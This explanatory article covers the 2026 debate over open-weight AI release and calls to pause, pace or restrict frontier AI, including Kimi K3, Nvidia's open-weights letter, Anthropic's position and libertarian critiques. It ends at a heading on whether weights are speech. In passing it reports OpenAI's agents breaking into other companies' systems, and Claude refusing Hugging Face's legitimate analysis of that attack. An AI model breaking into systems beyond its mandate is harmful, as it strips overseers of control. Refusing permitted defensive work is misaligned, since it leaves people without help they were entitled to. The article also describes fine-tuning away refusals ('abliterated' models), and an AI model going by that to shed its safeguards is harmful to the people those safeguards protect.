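# Open-source AI release and the calls to halt or restrict frontier AI

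## What open release means and what a halt would stop

Open release means publishing an AI model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training and that anyone needs in order to run it. The developer can instead keep the model on its own computers and sell access to it. A separate debate concerns future models. Some researchers, campaigners and executives want developers to stop or slow the training of more capable ones. In the last week of July 2026, this debate merged with the one over open release.

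On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced a model called Kimi K3. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures place K3 within one generation of the American frontier (the most capable general-purpose models of the day). Moonshot AI promised to release the weights on 27 July, and its *Kimi-K3* page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, counted down to that date. Meanwhile, American officials were considering action against Chinese models, including sanctions on laboratories they accused of stealing American research.

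The industry responded on 24 July, when twenty-five companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging Washington not to restrict open models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) attributes the letter to the shock of K3's debut and adds that Google and OpenAI, which had at first abstained, signed over the weekend. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August. Anthropic, which sells access to its Claude models and keeps their weights private, did not sign.

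On 27 July, in a reply published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied ever having sought a ban on open weights and called for mandatory safety testing. Moonshot put K3's weights online the same day. On 28 July employees of the frontier companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. Amodei was among the signatories, who numbered 1,134 that day according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026).

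### Weights, training and copying

A language model takes in text and computes what text is likely to come next. The form of the calculation is fixed, and the weights are the numbers that go into it. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that K3 has 2.8 trillion weights in files of 1.56 terabytes, so the whole model would fit on an ordinary two-terabyte hard drive. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that operating or modifying the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and technical skill.

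Training sets a model's weights. The developer starts with roughly random numbers, has the model predict the next piece of a text, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This first stage, called pre-training, repeats these steps over enormous quantities of text and uses most of the computing power. A second stage, post-training, teaches the model to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

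Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a much smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model to take medical notes, or a university might adapt one to a minority language. This costs much less than the original training because the weights already contain what the model learned then. The same procedure can teach a model to stop refusing requests, which is the main reason holding the weights gives a person so much more power than being allowed to use the model.

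In distillation, a "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so whoever trains the student needs the teacher's answers but not its weights. Keeping a model closed therefore does not fully protect it from copying, since anyone with an account can collect its answers. Distillation is common and often legitimate, for instance when a company makes a smaller and cheaper version of its own model. In 2026, American officials accused Chinese developers of distilling closed American models on an industrial scale.

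### Degrees of access

Developers can choose among several degrees of openness. Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels, from models that no outsider can access to models published with all their materials. Their scale has no separate level for gated download, in which a developer gives the weights only to applicants it approves. The table adds that level and leaves out fully private models.

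| Access | What a user can do | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted application | Type requests into a website or app | Read and filter requests, close accounts, change or withdraw the model | Midjourney v7 |
| Programming interface (API) | Send requests from other software and build products on the model | The same, though it may know little about the product's own users | Claude 4 |
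| API with fine-tuning | Train a variant on private data without holding the weights | The same, and also check the training data and delete the variant | GPT-5 |
| Gated download | Run, study and alter the model on private machines after approval | Choose the recipients and bind them by contract; it cannot watch use or erase copies | Meta's first LLaMA |
| Open weights | Download without approval, run offline, fine-tune, remove safeguards, pass copies on | Offer a new version; enforce licence terms against violators it can find | DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 |
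| Open source | All of that for any purpose, and also study and rework the training itself | Offer a new version | OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI |

The largest step on this scale is from API access to downloadable weights. When a model runs on the developer's machines, every request passes through them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that in 2026 Anthropic detected people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, banned the accounts and used what it had found to strengthen its safeguards. A developer has no requests to inspect if the model runs on someone else's hardware. Tse and colleagues note, however, that even closed developers see little of what their customers eventually do with the output.

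Gated download falls between open and closed release, and it restricts access only while every recipient keeps the files private. Meta gave the first LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023. In early March somebody posted the weights publicly, and after that Meta's approval process no longer controlled who had the model.

Models with open weights can still be used through a host. Seven companies besides Moonshot were soon offering K3 as a paid service, most of them at Moonshot's prices. These hosts can log their customers' requests and close their accounts, while Moonshot may see nothing. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen model in its customer service, says it runs its Chinese models only through approved American providers so that its data stay with those providers.

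"Open source" is the term that causes the most confusion. Strictly, an open-source system is one that anyone may use, study, modify and share for any purpose, with the materials needed to do so. Most published models do not meet this definition because their developers withhold the training data and code, and many also have licences that are too restrictive. BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience, came with weights, data and code but with restrictions on use. Under K3's licence, companies that sell access to models and have taken more than 20 million dollars in revenue over any twelve consecutive months must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. This protects Moonshot's own hosting business from larger competitors. It also makes K3 an open-weight model rather than an open-source one, although CBS News describes Kimi as both. Moonshot consistently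 says "open weight", for which Willison gives it credit. Specialists still disagree about which materials a developer must publish for a model to count as open source.

### Why publication cannot be reversed

A developer can release a closed model at any time but cannot undo the release, because each download is a complete copy that works without contacting the developer again. Hugging Face or the code-sharing site GitHub can take the files down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misuse. A determined person will look for another site that has rehosted the files, or for somebody who kept a copy.

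A company that hosts its model can fix a flaw for all its users at once, but one that has published the weights can only release a corrected version. Users may ignore it, including those who have already built products on the old one. Altered copies spread in the same way as originals. According to CBS News, a search on Hugging Face for "abliterated", a word for models altered to remove their tendency to refuse requests, returns more than 8,000 results.

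Neither side of the July exchange disputed any of this. Nvidia and its co-signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Anthropic also says that released weights cannot be withdrawn. The two sides disagree about how much this irreversibility should count against the benefits of release, and both have a financial interest in the answer. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, and Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic would face less competition if its customers could not turn to free models.

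Earlier that summer, Anthropic suspended its hosted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with American export controls, then restored access (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). No order could have suspended K3 in this way after 27 July. But keeping a model's weights closed does not guarantee that its developer can withdraw it completely. A thief who copied the weights would hold them as permanently as anyone who downloaded an open model, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft up to December 2025. A student model distilled from a hosted service also keeps working after the service shuts down.

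### How the two debates developed

OpenAI faced the problem of irreversibility in February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2. Citing the risk of misuse, it published only a small version at first, then larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November. This became the best-known case of staged release, which means widening access in steps with checks between them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not publish another language model's weights until August 2025, after a delay that OpenAI said was for safety.

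The best-known demand for a halt came from a non-profit outside the companies, the Future of Life Institute. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling on all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The laboratories did not pause. The letter did not call for a ban on publishing weights.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. From then on, anyone proposing to stop or withhold American models had to say what they would do about strong Chinese models that were free to download.

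### Five proposals that people confuse

By the summer of 2026 "restricting AI" could mean at least five things, and they act on different people at different moments.

A halt would stop developers from training models more capable than the existing ones, either for a fixed period (a pause) or until they had met stated conditions. It would apply both to companies that sell access and to those that give their weights away, because both must train a model first. It would not affect models already published. People could keep running K3, but whether they could also keep fine-tuning it, or distill a stronger model into it, would depend on how the rule distinguished adapting a model from creating a more capable one. A person can support a halt without objecting to open weights. Elon Musk signed the pause letter of March 2023, and a year later his company xAI published the weights of its model Grok-1.

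Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier AI development without stopping it. "Pacing the Frontier" asks only for the means to do this if the need arises. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they do not want a pause. Support for pacing does not imply hostility to open release. OpenAI signed the letter of 24 July and also endorsed pacing. Its statement on pacing, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, names the open-source community among the partners the company hopes to work with. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has long argued for acceleration, yet after the company's agents broke into other companies' systems in July, he said that developers might have to pace their work so that society could prepare, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports.

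Mandatory testing comes later, between training and release. A developer may build any model but must submit it to tests for dangerous capabilities before offering it to others. Depending on the rule, a bad result might require the developer to add safeguards, restrict access, or keep the weights private. In the last case, the rule would have the same effect on that model as a ban on open weights, which may be why critics treat the two policies as one. Amodei wants tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, but opposes banning open weights as a category.

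A ban on publishing weights would forbid only one form of release, so a company could still train the most powerful model in the world and sell access to it. China has moved some way in this direction without slowing down. In autumn 2026 its Ministry of Commerce proposed export limits on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, and the proposal could also restrict the deployment of "world-leading" language models abroad. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Alibaba still built and launched its latest flagship Qwen model, but no longer gave away the weights of the full version.

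The last proposal, a ban on using certain foreign models, applies to customers. American companies would have to stop using Kimi or Qwen, but the weights would stay online, and people outside the ban's reach could still download them. People can support such a ban without favouring AI regulation in general. Reuters reported in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* that American officials had considered making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, to discourage it while keeping to a broader stance against AI regulation. They had not imposed a ban. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing", implying that he did not want a ban, though he avoided saying so outright (Fortune, 2026).

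## The case for releasing weights by default

Supporters of release by default think that developers should normally publish a finished model's weights, and that anyone who wants to prevent this should have to point to a demonstrated harm. They make five main arguments: outsiders find flaws that a developer misses; safety research needs the weights; users who hold a model do not depend on the company that made it; competition lowers prices and spreads the gains; and a few firms in sole control of the best AI would themselves be a danger. These arguments rest on different premises, and some have much better evidence than others.

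### The letter of 24 July 2026

Most of this case appears in "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", a letter that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted in his first post on X. The letter begins with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose successors' software now supports most of the internet. Nvidia and the other signatories argue that the United States will lead in AI by getting it into factories, hospitals, farms and small businesses, where most of the work does not need the most powerful model. They ask Washington to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation as a normal technique, but accept that the law should deal with unlawful copying from closed models.

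Developers lose control over weights once they release them. The signatories respond that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable strength. That is a benefit to weigh against the risk, but it does not provide a way to correct a mistaken release. The argument therefore depends on whether openness helps defenders more than attackers, and Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more.

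The first twenty-five signatories included sellers of hardware and cloud services (Nvidia, Dell, IBM, Microsoft), developers that publish weights (Meta, Mistral, Arcee AI), investors (Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator), Hugging Face, and two long-standing open-source organisations, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that the biggest absentees, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had the most to gain from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google soon joined, but Anthropic did not. PPC Land put the total at 77 organisations by 27 July, and by 3 August more than 270 had signed Nvidia's letter, including Amazon, AMD, Intel and SpaceX.

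Many of these companies would earn more if open models spread. Nvidia would sell more chips, but it has another reason to favor them. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of Nvidia's big customers, are trying to depend less on it, partly by building their own chips. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) observes that Nvidia therefore has a reason to want many smaller customers, none of them strong enough to do the same. Hugging Face's business is the platform on which people share models. Replit builds its coding service on other companies' models and wants cheaper suppliers. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, adds that academics support open models because their own research depends on them.

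Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggests that how a company makes money helps predict its position. OpenAI and Google don't fit this pattern well, since both mostly sell access to closed models but signed the letter. Forlini thinks OpenAI may fear officials dictating which models a company can offer, a fear made more real by the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5. Signing was also easy, because the letter commits nobody to publishing anything. Nvidia itself says the world needs both closed and open models.

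### Outside scrutiny and the comparison with software

The scrutiny argument had wide support before the letter. In 2023 Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* attracted 1,821 signatures, including those of Yann LeCun of Meta, the security specialist Bruce Schneier, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa and Taiwan's digital minister, Audrey Tang. The signatories accepted that people can abuse open models but said the same of proprietary ones, and argued that public access and scrutiny had made technology safer "time and again". They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight proprietary control could protect society. They also acknowledged that they differed on how developers should manage and release open-source AI, so the statement supports openness in general more clearly than it supports publishing every model.

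The usual evidence for releasing weights comes from software. In *Towards a Transparent AI Future*, LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets and models, cites the Linux operating system as proof that a worldwide community finds and fixes flaws promptly. A programmer who suspects a fault in Linux can read the source code, which is written for people to read, and look for the lines responsible. She sends a correction to the maintainers, who review it and add it to the official version, and users then install the update.

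Nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code. No single number among K3's 2.8 trillion makes it refuse a request or invent a citation, because such behaviour comes from many numbers acting together. Outsiders look for faults mainly by running the model on many inputs and examining the answers, which they can also do with a closed model through its API. With the weights, they can do this without the developer's filters or permission, and repeat the test on exactly the same model. This advantage is real, but much smaller than that of having source code.

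Repairing a model differs even more from repairing software. Correcting a model usually means training it further, which can introduce new faults, so the developer must test the whole model again. Users of either can ignore a fix, and many computers run old software with known holes. But a hole in software usually endangers the person running it, who therefore has a reason to update, whereas someone who wants a model's help with an attack has a reason to keep the version with the weakest safeguards. The history of open-source software thus gives good grounds for expecting outsiders to find faults in open models, but much weaker grounds for expecting everyone who matters to adopt the fixes.

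The July signatories are right that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, but they give no example of outsiders finding a flaw in an open model and getting it fixed. Amodei disputes their claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and wants tests before release to settle the matter.

### Research that needs the weights

Some experiments are impossible through an ordinary API. Interpretability researchers, for example, study how a model arrives at its answers. They record the intermediate numbers that the model's layers produce as it processes a text, look for a pattern that accompanies, say, false statements, then alter the pattern and check whether the answer changes. An API typically returns the answer and little else. Researchers also want a permanent copy so that another laboratory can repeat an experiment after the developer has replaced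 the model. Huang made a broader point in March 2026, telling the podcaster Lex Fridman that research is hard "if everything is proprietary", according to Jose in *After Jensen Huang’s exit, what lies ahead for Nvidia’s open-source AI ambitions?*.

A developer could give the weights only to approved laboratories rather than to everyone. But the company would then choose who examines its models, and the leak of Meta's first LLaMA showed how quickly approved access can become public access. Researchers could also work on smaller open models, which would be enough for some questions, but they would need the largest ones to study behaviour that appears only at scale.

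James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, thinks open weights give researchers too little. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), he agrees with the instinct behind the July letter but calls the release of weights without training data and code "open distribution". People who have only the weights can run the model but cannot see its training data, so they cannot, for instance, study how the data shaped the model's cultural assumptions or audit how fairly the data represents different populations. Landay wants developers to meet the highest standard in the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which requires releasing the code, the tools and either the training data or a thorough, auditable account of it.

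Open releases rarely include the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases, and none of them did. A Swiss public consortium has shown that it can be done by training a national model on public supercomputers and publishing the weights, data and training code.

Landay's objection weakens some of the five arguments more than others. A hospital that wants to run a model privately needs only the weights, but a researcher studying why the model favours one culture's assumptions needs the data. Landay also notes that the research behind the transformer, the design used in modern language models, was published, so other laboratories could examine and build on it. This is a good reason to publish methods, but a company could publish its methods and still keep its weights private.

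### Control over data and suppliers

Customers of a closed model send their data to its developer, who can raise the price, change the model or withdraw it. According to a June 2026 essay by the security researcher Niels Provos, summarised by Noqta, people who run an open model keep it inside their own security perimeter, stay on the exact version they have tested, and record all of its reasoning for later audit. No government can revoke their access overnight. Landay adds that customers become more dependent on a closed service over time, because it accumulates their history and makes leaving harder.

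Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives a more practical reason. A rescue drone or an electric car may be unable to wait even tens of milliseconds for a distant server, and it must keep working when the connection fails. A model on the device avoids both problems. Depending on closed models caused a different problem for Hugging Face in July, while it was investigating the break-in by OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like carrying one out, so Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

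Open models also serve people whom commercial suppliers neglect. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It works under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa photograph cassava leaves and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal.

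Control over a model requires money and skill. In a 2026 survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79 per cent used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Developers most often named infrastructure costs as an obstacle, followed by security, privacy or compliance concerns. Mozilla, which signed the July letter, blames poor tooling rather than the models. A customer can avoid some of the difficulty by renting an open model from a host, and can move the same model to another host if prices rise.

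This argument has the firmest support of the five, and Anthropic accepts it. Amodei agrees that open weights give customers more control, and he calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". However, many of the best examples, such as the cassava app, involve models far below the frontier. These examples are good reasons to publish small models but have little bearing on whether to publish the world's most powerful one.

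### Competition and the cost of training

Published weights make it cheaper to enter the market, because a new company can adapt an existing model instead of paying to train its own. The July signatories expect this to create competition among developers and among suppliers of chips, cloud services and applications. In Mozilla's *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI*, Susan Athey, Ajay Agrawal and other economists predicted a large benefit to the world economy at very low cost, and expected security agencies to work on limiting misuse.

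Prices give the argument some support. According to Mozilla, the best open model at the start of September 2026 scored three points below the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several benchmarks, and cost 60 per cent as much. The lowest price of GPT-4-level performance had fallen about sixtyfold in 45 months. Closed developers also cut prices over that period, so open weights may explain only part of the fall. Open models do not always get cheaper, either. On 16 August, DeepSeek raised its output price to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old level.

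The figures on usage appear to conflict. Jose cites a paper co-authored by Frank Nagle of MIT in which closed models account for about 80 per cent of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models handling the most text there in August 2026 had open weights, seven of them Chinese. The two counts probably cover different periods, and a list of the ten largest does not measure total share. OpenRouter's figures also exclude the many customers who buy directly from a developer.

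Artzi raises a harder problem, funding, which is also a second weakness in the comparison with software. Programmers can build open-source software largely by contributing their own time, but training a large model takes expensive hardware and electricity. If Chinese developers have relied on distillation, as American officials allege, then the closed companies whose models they copied paid part of the cost. Artzi also suspects state subsidies in China, although he says such inferences are always partly speculation.

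Brookings replies that Linux and Android became the basis of profitable businesses, and that developers of open models can charge for hosting them and adapting them to a customer's needs. But investors have so far put far less money into these developers than into OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies that profit from something else can also fund open models. According to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*, Nvidia agreed to a $6 billion deal in August with Poolside, an American coding startup, to support open AI development. Lower prices thus depend on sponsors who could change their minds, as Alibaba did over its latest flagship model.

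### Power in a few hands

The last argument is political. Landay warns that if a few firms control the best models, those firms decide who may use them, what they cost, and whose values are built in. In an August 2026 exchange summarised by TechFeed, the investor Gavin Baker argued that if AI is dangerous, society can either confine it to a few companies and politicians or spread it as widely as possible. History, he added, gives little reason to expect absolute power to be benevolent. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, agreed that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Both men assume that publishing weights spreads power.

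Amodei rejected the choice in a post on X on 15 August. He wrote that institutions can also spread power, much as courts protect vulnerable people better than mobs do. He also argued that AI "structurally" tends to concentrate power, for reasons unrelated to regulation. He meant the scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably when developers train them with more computing power and data, so whoever has the most chips can train the best model. Chips also matter after training, because a university and a technology giant may download the same weights, but the giant can run thousands of copies, for longer and on harder problems. He conceded that open weights help somewhat, but said they mostly shift power to those with the most computing capacity, the frontier companies and perhaps the hardware makers.

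Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) accepts Amodei's premise but not his conclusion about open weights. Since the 1970s, computers have become smaller and more widely distributed, while AI models have grown and moved into larger data centres. The essay lists America's weakness in open-weight AI among the trends that threaten a more decentralised future.

Amodei has an interest in this argument, since Anthropic owns or rents a great deal of computing power and sells access to models that compete with free ones. But events since July have given him some support. The open-weight movement, which opposes dependence on a few companies, has come to depend heavily on Nvidia. Nvidia has the largest share of the market for AI chips, and in September it agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, with completion expected in the first half of 2027. The Justice Department has asked whether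 the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. When Huang resigned in November, developers worried that Nvidia might stop supporting open models. The board soon moved to reinstate him after Trump and Vice-President Vance intervened, partly because they saw him as the protector of American open-weight AI, according to sources in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*.

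The two sides could test their disagreement by measuring what an ordinary organisation can run. In September, according to Mozilla, the best model that fitted on one server scored ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best for a single graphics chip scored twenty-three below. If those gaps shrink, a town council or a small company will be able to run something close to the best AI available, but if they widen, Amodei's argument gets stronger. The benefit of running more copies also matters. One competent copy may be enough to take a clinic's notes, whereas a laboratory using AI to design better AI could put a million copies to work. Amodei's argument is most convincing for tasks that benefit from many copies, which probably also confer the most power.

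If open models disperse economic power, closed companies should also find it harder to raise prices and keep customers as strong rivals appear, and their revenue should reflect this. They had not suffered much by August 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was running at about 65 billion dollars a year, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Kahn. That was more than seven times its pace at the end of 2025. But K3 had been available for only a few weeks, and nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have grown without open competitors.

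Some supporters of openness had recognised the importance of computing power three years earlier. On 29 March 2023, LAION responded to the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause by proposing that democratic governments build a public research facility modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) called for the facility to have at least 100,000 of the most advanced AI chips, overseen by democratically elected institutions, to train models that anyone could use and study. It argued that a slowdown would leave companies and states to make progress "in the dark" while public researchers lost the chance to examine advanced systems. The proposal answers Amodei better than publishing weights alone, because it would also put the means of training under public control. Open Future's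 *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* welcomed the proposal for looking beyond regulation to public capacity.

The petition collected 3,627 signatures, and openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023) lists it as failed. The Swiss model shows that a public body can train and release a model in full, though on a far smaller scale than LAION wanted. Unlike the July 2026 signatories, LAION made an exception for high-risk work, which it wanted done in laboratories with defined security levels, like those that handle dangerous pathogens. Selected experts there would study hazards, prepare countermeasures, and publish the results of their safety research.

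## The libertarian case against restriction

Libertarians think people should be free to do as they like with their own property as long as they violate no one else's rights, and that a government needs a strong reason to stop them. On open weights, they side with the companies that signed Nvidia's letter, but for a different reason. Those companies say publishing weights does good. A libertarian can doubt that and still deny that the state may forbid a company to publish or train a model. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, published a week after K3's debut, Stout (2026) described the dispute as less about what AI can do than about who may build, copy and distribute it.

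### Permission and the burden of proof

Adam Thierer, who now works at the free-market R Street Institute, is the best-known advocate of "permissionless innovation". In *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (Technology Liberation Front, 2017), he defines it as the idea that experiments with new technologies "should generally be permitted by default" unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm, and that society can deal with problems later. The rival rule, the precautionary principle, would hold an invention back until its developer proved it harmless. Thierer's book for the Mercatus Center, *Permissionless Innovation*, puts the burden of proof on those who favour precaution.

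He places it there because he regards innovation as the most important influence on long-term human well-being, and because he thinks people learn what is safe mainly by trying things. In Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, he argues that early planes, trains and cars were all risky, and that only trial and error made them safer. The comparison only partly fits open weights. An aircraft maker can ground the rest of the fleet after a crash while it looks for the cause, but a developer cannot recall weights, so waiting for harm before acting may be too late. Thierer's rule does make an exception for serious harm, and according to Reason it leaves room for testing, certification and some regulation. People still dispute how much evidence a government needs before it uses the exception.

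In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Ben Brooks argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce by less burdensome means. He adds that a risk estimate includes a degree of confidence as well as a probability and a size, that estimates of AI catastrophe inspire little confidence, and that nobody would accept limits on groceries or electricity on such evidence. Brooks is a fellow at Harvard who used to lead public policy for Stability AI, the company behind the open image model Stable Diffusion.

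Brooks concedes more than most on this side of the debate. He accepts that an open model is easier to misuse than an equally capable closed one and may be impossible to withdraw. If necessary, he would require frontier developers to obtain outside tests before release, share the results with government institutes and document their decision. This is close to what Amodei wants. The main difference is that Brooks would leave the final choice with the developer.

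Brooks wrote in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which found hundreds of vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. So for cyberattacks, at least, some of the evidence he asked for now exists. R Street instead uses Mythos to ask whether closing off one provider controls a capability at all, or only determines who can get it easily.

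The burden of proof matters most when nobody can measure the risk, but in those cases a rigid rule fails whether it puts the burden on developers or on the government. No developer can prove that a general-purpose model will never cause harm. If a catastrophe would be unprecedented, a government that insisted on evidence of concrete harm might get it only from the catastrophe itself. Thierer admits that people have no shared definition of technological harm, and he recommends "soft law", meaning codes of conduct and standards that companies and officials negotiate together.

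### What a regulator can know

Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society" gave libertarians their main argument against planning. He pointed out that much of the knowledge an economy runs on is local and short-lived, such as a shipper's knowledge of which vessels are sailing half empty. No central office can collect it in time. Prices convey some of it instead. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users around the world use less of it without needing to know why.

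A regulator deciding whether developers may publish a general-purpose model would face the same difficulty, because it would have to weigh uses it had never heard of. Brooks makes this point without citing Hayek, arguing that the people who deploy a model know best what performance they need. By August 2025 developers had shared more than 140,000 variants of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, and no official could have listed their purposes beforehand. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, likewise argues that open and closed models suit different tasks, so policy should not favour either. It cites Hugging Face's use of an open model to investigate the July break-in, though it wrongly attributes the attack to Claude instead of OpenAI's agents.

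The argument works well against officials who want to approve uses one by one, but less well for catastrophic hazards. A few specialists, some with access to classified information, can test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. That knowledge isn't spread across thousands of users, and a farmer diagnosing cassava disease with the same weights has none to add. Prices don't help either, since the buyer and seller of a model do not pay for harm to strangers.

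In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek accepted that a state could prohibit certain poisons, or require precautions in using them, without damaging competition. A regulator would still be bad at estimating the benefits lost to a prohibition, because it would never learn of most of the uses it had prevented. His reasoning therefore supports testing models for a few named dangers over requiring a licence to publish any model.

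### Capture, and whom the rules exempt

Regulatory capture occurs when firms turn their industry's rules to their own advantage, usually against competitors. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971 by arguing that industries often seek regulation because licences and standards keep newcomers out. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

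Sacks said in May 2025 that people could legitimately worry about superintelligence escaping control, but that companies were exaggerating the concern beyond any evidence, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account on a partisan site. In August 2026 he attacked a proposal to test models through a body like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in line while China pulled ahead. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that he and other critics have the same suspicion of warnings about open weights.

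A company can profit from a good rule, so its motive alone does not show that the rule is bad. It is more useful to check who is exempt. In August, Amodei replied to the charge by saying that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. He said that SB 53, the California frontier-model law Anthropic supported, completely exempts companies below $500 million, and that SB 1047, an earlier bill the governor vetoed, had a lower threshold. He added that the federal tests he favours would be lighter for models behind the frontier, and that pacing would hold back only the leaders.

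SB 53 only partly exempts smaller companies. One that trains a model above the law's computing threshold must still publish a transparency report and notify the state of serious incidents; its low revenue spares it only the heavier duties. But a startup that only builds a product on someone else's model has no duties under the law, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic wrote the rules to crush startups. In Massachusetts, Anthropic also backed a stricter frontier AI bill than the one OpenAI endorsed, and it would have bound Anthropic itself.

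These exemptions are most generous to the companies that threaten Anthropic least. Brooks describes a "regulatory cliff" where an open developer loses its exemption just as its models become good enough to compete with the leaders. It then faces duties that suit closed companies better, because they keep control of their models. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed going further by licensing only low-risk frontier models for open release. In Brooks's reading, this would make it a crime to upload or even download the others.

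Two of Anthropic's other requests, stricter chip export controls and action against distillation, fit the charge of regulatory capture more closely. AI Central's *Cui Bono* observes that both would protect the investment of companies that have already trained frontier models. Action against distillation would burden followers because they distil from leaders. Opponents of restriction also have commercial interests. Two days before Nvidia's letter appeared, the Little Tech Association wrote to the White House on behalf of 179 startups that needed cheap foreign models to stay in business.

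When Amodei and Altman both spoke of pacing the frontier in September, Sacks told them to "go ahead". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reports that he told them their two companies were the frontier and needed nobody's permission to slow down. He wrote that if they refused to do so without their preferred regulation, the public would know it was another bid for regulatory capture. A voluntary slowdown is acceptable to a libertarian. But a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to one that does not, so reluctance to go first is weak evidence of bad faith.

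### Whether weights are speech

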